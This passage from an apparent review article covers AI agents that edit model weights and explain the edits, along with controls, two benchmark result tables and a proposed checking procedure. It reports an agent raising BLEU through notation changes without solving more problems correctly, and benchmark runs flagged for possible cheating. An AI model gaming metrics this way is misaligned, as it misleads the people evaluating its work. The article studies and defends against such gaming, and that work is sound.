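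Other explanations had nothing to do with weights. One read, in full, "The cost of one chair is $11", which the model had copied from a practice answer. The model's choice of edits also depended on the order in which the program listed the tensors. When they were listed by layer, 62% of valid edits were in the first layer on the list, compared with 2.9% when the order was random. These failures come from a very small model with no tools for analysing weights, so they are weak evidence of how well a frontier model explains its edits.

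A useful test should give different results depending on whether the explanation is true. In one experiment in *Scalpel and Brush*, the maths model had to sort short comments into seven emotion classes, but it gave a valid label for only 39% of the test comments. The agent concluded that the model's internal state already contained information about the emotion, and changed seven rows of the output weights to turn that information into an answer. But the edit might have helped only because it made the model choose one of the seven labels.

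The agent tested this possibility itself. It made one edit that only forces a valid label and another that uses random directions in the same rows. The score is macro-F1, which combines precision and recall for each of the seven classes and averages the results. Its maximum is 1.

| Version | Valid labels | Macro-F1 on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 39% | 0.100 |
| Forces a valid label | 100% | 0.101 |
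| Random directions | 97% | 0.103 |
| Full edit | 100% | 0.415 |

This supports the agent's explanation. Koltcov and colleagues then used ridge regression, a standard statistical method, to fill in the rows the agent had chosen, and the resulting edit scored 0.424. The agent's main contribution was therefore finding where and how to intervene, not calculating especially good values.

An explanation can also be true but describe a less interesting change than the score suggests. On differential equations, the agent's goal was to raise BLEU, which measures how closely the symbols in an answer match those in a reference. In all three runs, the agent noticed that BLEU depends on notation, such as braces around subscripts, and edited the model to use the reference style. BLEU rose by 24% to 32% on second-order equations in the test set. The edited models solved 76% to 83% of these equations correctly,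 compared with 81% for the original. The researchers checked the solutions by substitution and did not show the agent the results. When they made one of the edits 1.5 times as strong, the share of correct solutions on practice data fell from 88% to 40%, while BLEU stayed above its original value.

Another approach is to build a second intervention from the explanation and see whether it has the same effect. Syed noticed that many of the gradient-chosen weights multiply activations that hardly change from token to token. If this explains how the edit works, changing these weights should be like adding a fixed vector at every position. Syed calculated the vectors for an edit confined to four columns of such weights and added them to the unedited model. Accuracy on 96 problems was 45.8% with the vectors, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original. The model finished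 its reasoning in fewer answers with the vectors than with the edit (57 against 69), so the explanation is good but incomplete.

In the looped transformer, the explanation was that the model hesitates too much, an idea that wasn't in the agent's instructions. To test this, Fan, Wang and colleagues reduced the output weights of random tokens about as common as "wait" and "Hmm". At six, eight and twelve passes, only the change to the hesitation tokens helped.

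Explanations drawn directly from weights need controls too. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Claude Opus 5.5 received the weights of small image classifiers as text. It had no code, could not run the networks, and did not know what the outputs meant. It did some calculations well, such as working out that training had stopped on one network after about three steps.

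Claude was much less reliable about what the networks had learned. On networks trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known set of vehicle and animal photos, it found that the output weights fall into two groups and matched them to the right classes. When the outputs of one network were reordered, Claude still found the two groups, but all nine pairs of classes it interpreted were wrong because it assumed the standard order. It also mistook an accurate classifier of satellite images for a classifier of animal photos and labelled the output for trees "frog".

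These were mostly single runs, without editing or the tools agents normally have. But the reordering test is easy to run, and it distinguishes reading from recall much as hiding the head numbers would for an agent that explains circuits.

### Benchmarks with known faults

An explanation of a fault is easier to check when someone planted the fault deliberately. In *Bench the Weights*, Faro, Lopardo and colleagues (2026) had an agent plant two or three bugs in each of 42 public networks with up to 230 million weights. In a small example, six units of a digit classifier respond to mirrored strokes, and the next layer reads their outputs in the wrong order. Fixing only one of these bugs recovers almost none of the lost performance.

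A second agent then tries to repair each network without being told that the network has bugs. It has 25 minutes of working time, 50 forward passes and no gradients. Its score is the share of lost performance it recovers on hidden data. If the bugs lower accuracy from 71% to 12% and the repair raises it to 49%, recovery is (49 − 12) / (71 − 12) = 63%. A problem counts as solved at 75% recovery.

| Model | Average recovery | Problems solved |
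|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 49.0% | 34.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 38.0% | 28.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 35.9% | 21.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 33.1% | 21.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.7% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 27.7% | 28.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 20.4% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 20.0% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.7% | 1.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 16.0% | 4.8% |

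The other seven models recovered between 3.9% and 11.0%. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so progress has been fast. Time also matters a lot. On nine of the problems, Gemini 4 Neon recovered 25% in 25 minutes and 83% in two hours.

Most agents found the bugs but failed afterwards, often because they undid a correct edit when the score didn't move. Keeping only edits that improve the score protects against luck, but it also discards half of a repair that works only when complete. In the strongest runs, agents kept such edits and compared the network's behaviour on the same inputs before and after each change.

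WeightBench, by Marasini and colleagues, covers more kinds of task but tests fewer models. Its score multiplies the improvement by penalties for side effects and for the use of the edit and compute budgets:

score = gain × e^(−2.23 × damage) × (1 − 0.1 × edit used) × (1 − 0.1 × compute used)

If an edit achieves half the possible gain, lowers performance on other tasks by 10 points and uses up both budgets, its score is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.32.

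| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Opus 5.5 | DeepSeek v4-flash | GPT-6.1-sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read weights | 10 | 0.671 | 0.656 | 0.744 | 0.470 | 0.928 |
| Fix a network | 13 | 0.300 | 0.381 | 0.404 | 0.187 | 0.571 |
| Recognise impossible edits | 5 | 0.491 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.181 | 0.260 |
| Write a network | 6 | 0.369 | 0.569 | 0.829 | 0.000 | 0.863 |
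| Compress without data | 8 | 0.177 | 0.225 | 0.207 | 0.238 | 0.220 |

GPT-6.1-sol attempted only nine of the 13 repair tasks, leaving out the four about reasoning loops. All these scores are lower bounds, because an automatic audit flags runs for possible cheating, and flagged runs count as zero until a person reviews them. Nobody has reviewed any yet. The audit flagged 13 of DeepSeek's 42 runs.

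The benchmark mixes impossible edits, which require knowledge the model never had, with edits that are difficult but possible. The Claude models told the two apart no better than guessing, which scores about 0.5. An agent that can't make this distinction may describe an edit as adding ability when it only removes an obstacle.

### A checking procedure

The steps below combine the most useful checks from these studies. The two right-hand columns show which checks agents have carried out and which people added.

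| Step | Done by agents | Imposed from outside |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the data into practice problems, a check set that shows only totals, and a hidden test set | | Fan, Wang and colleagues set up all three |
| 2. Write down the explanation before testing the edit | Agents did this when told to | Faro and colleagues required a one-line hypothesis before each piece of code |
| 3. Drop the edit if the check set doesn't confirm it, but test the parts of a repair together first | The looped-transformer agent finished only one of four rounds with a confirmed edit | Fan, Wang and colleagues set the rule |
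| 4. Compare it with random edits of the same size in the same place | Astra tried a random direction in its original maths search, and an agent in *Scalpel and Brush* made its own random controls | Yang, Huang and colleagues shuffled the published edit |
| 5. Compare it with other settings, a better prompt and a small gradient edit | | Yang, Wang and Bai tested settings, Koltcov and colleagues prompts, and Syed gradients |
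| 6. Test a prediction that would fail if the explanation were false | An agent in *Scalpel and Brush* made the edit that only forces a valid label | Fan, Wang and colleagues changed random tokens |
| 7. Measure something the agent wasn't trying to improve, including related skills | | Koltcov and colleagues checked solutions, and Yang, Huang and colleagues tested distance questions |
| 8. Repeat the whole search, and choose in advance which runs to report | | Ling and colleagues and Koltcov and colleagues ran repeated searches |
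| 9. Freeze the edit and run the hidden test once | | Researchers ran the final tests |

Agents have also reported their own failures. In *Temporal Weight Surgery* (2026), Astra edited Qwen3.5-0.8B to help it find moments in videos. After one session, Astra reported no reliable improvement on held-out data, and the researchers found the same in their own test. An agent could also run the comparisons in step 5, since they need only the unedited model and some computing time. Steps 1 and 9 have to stay outside the agent's control, because a test set is no longer hidden once the agent can use the results to choose an edit.
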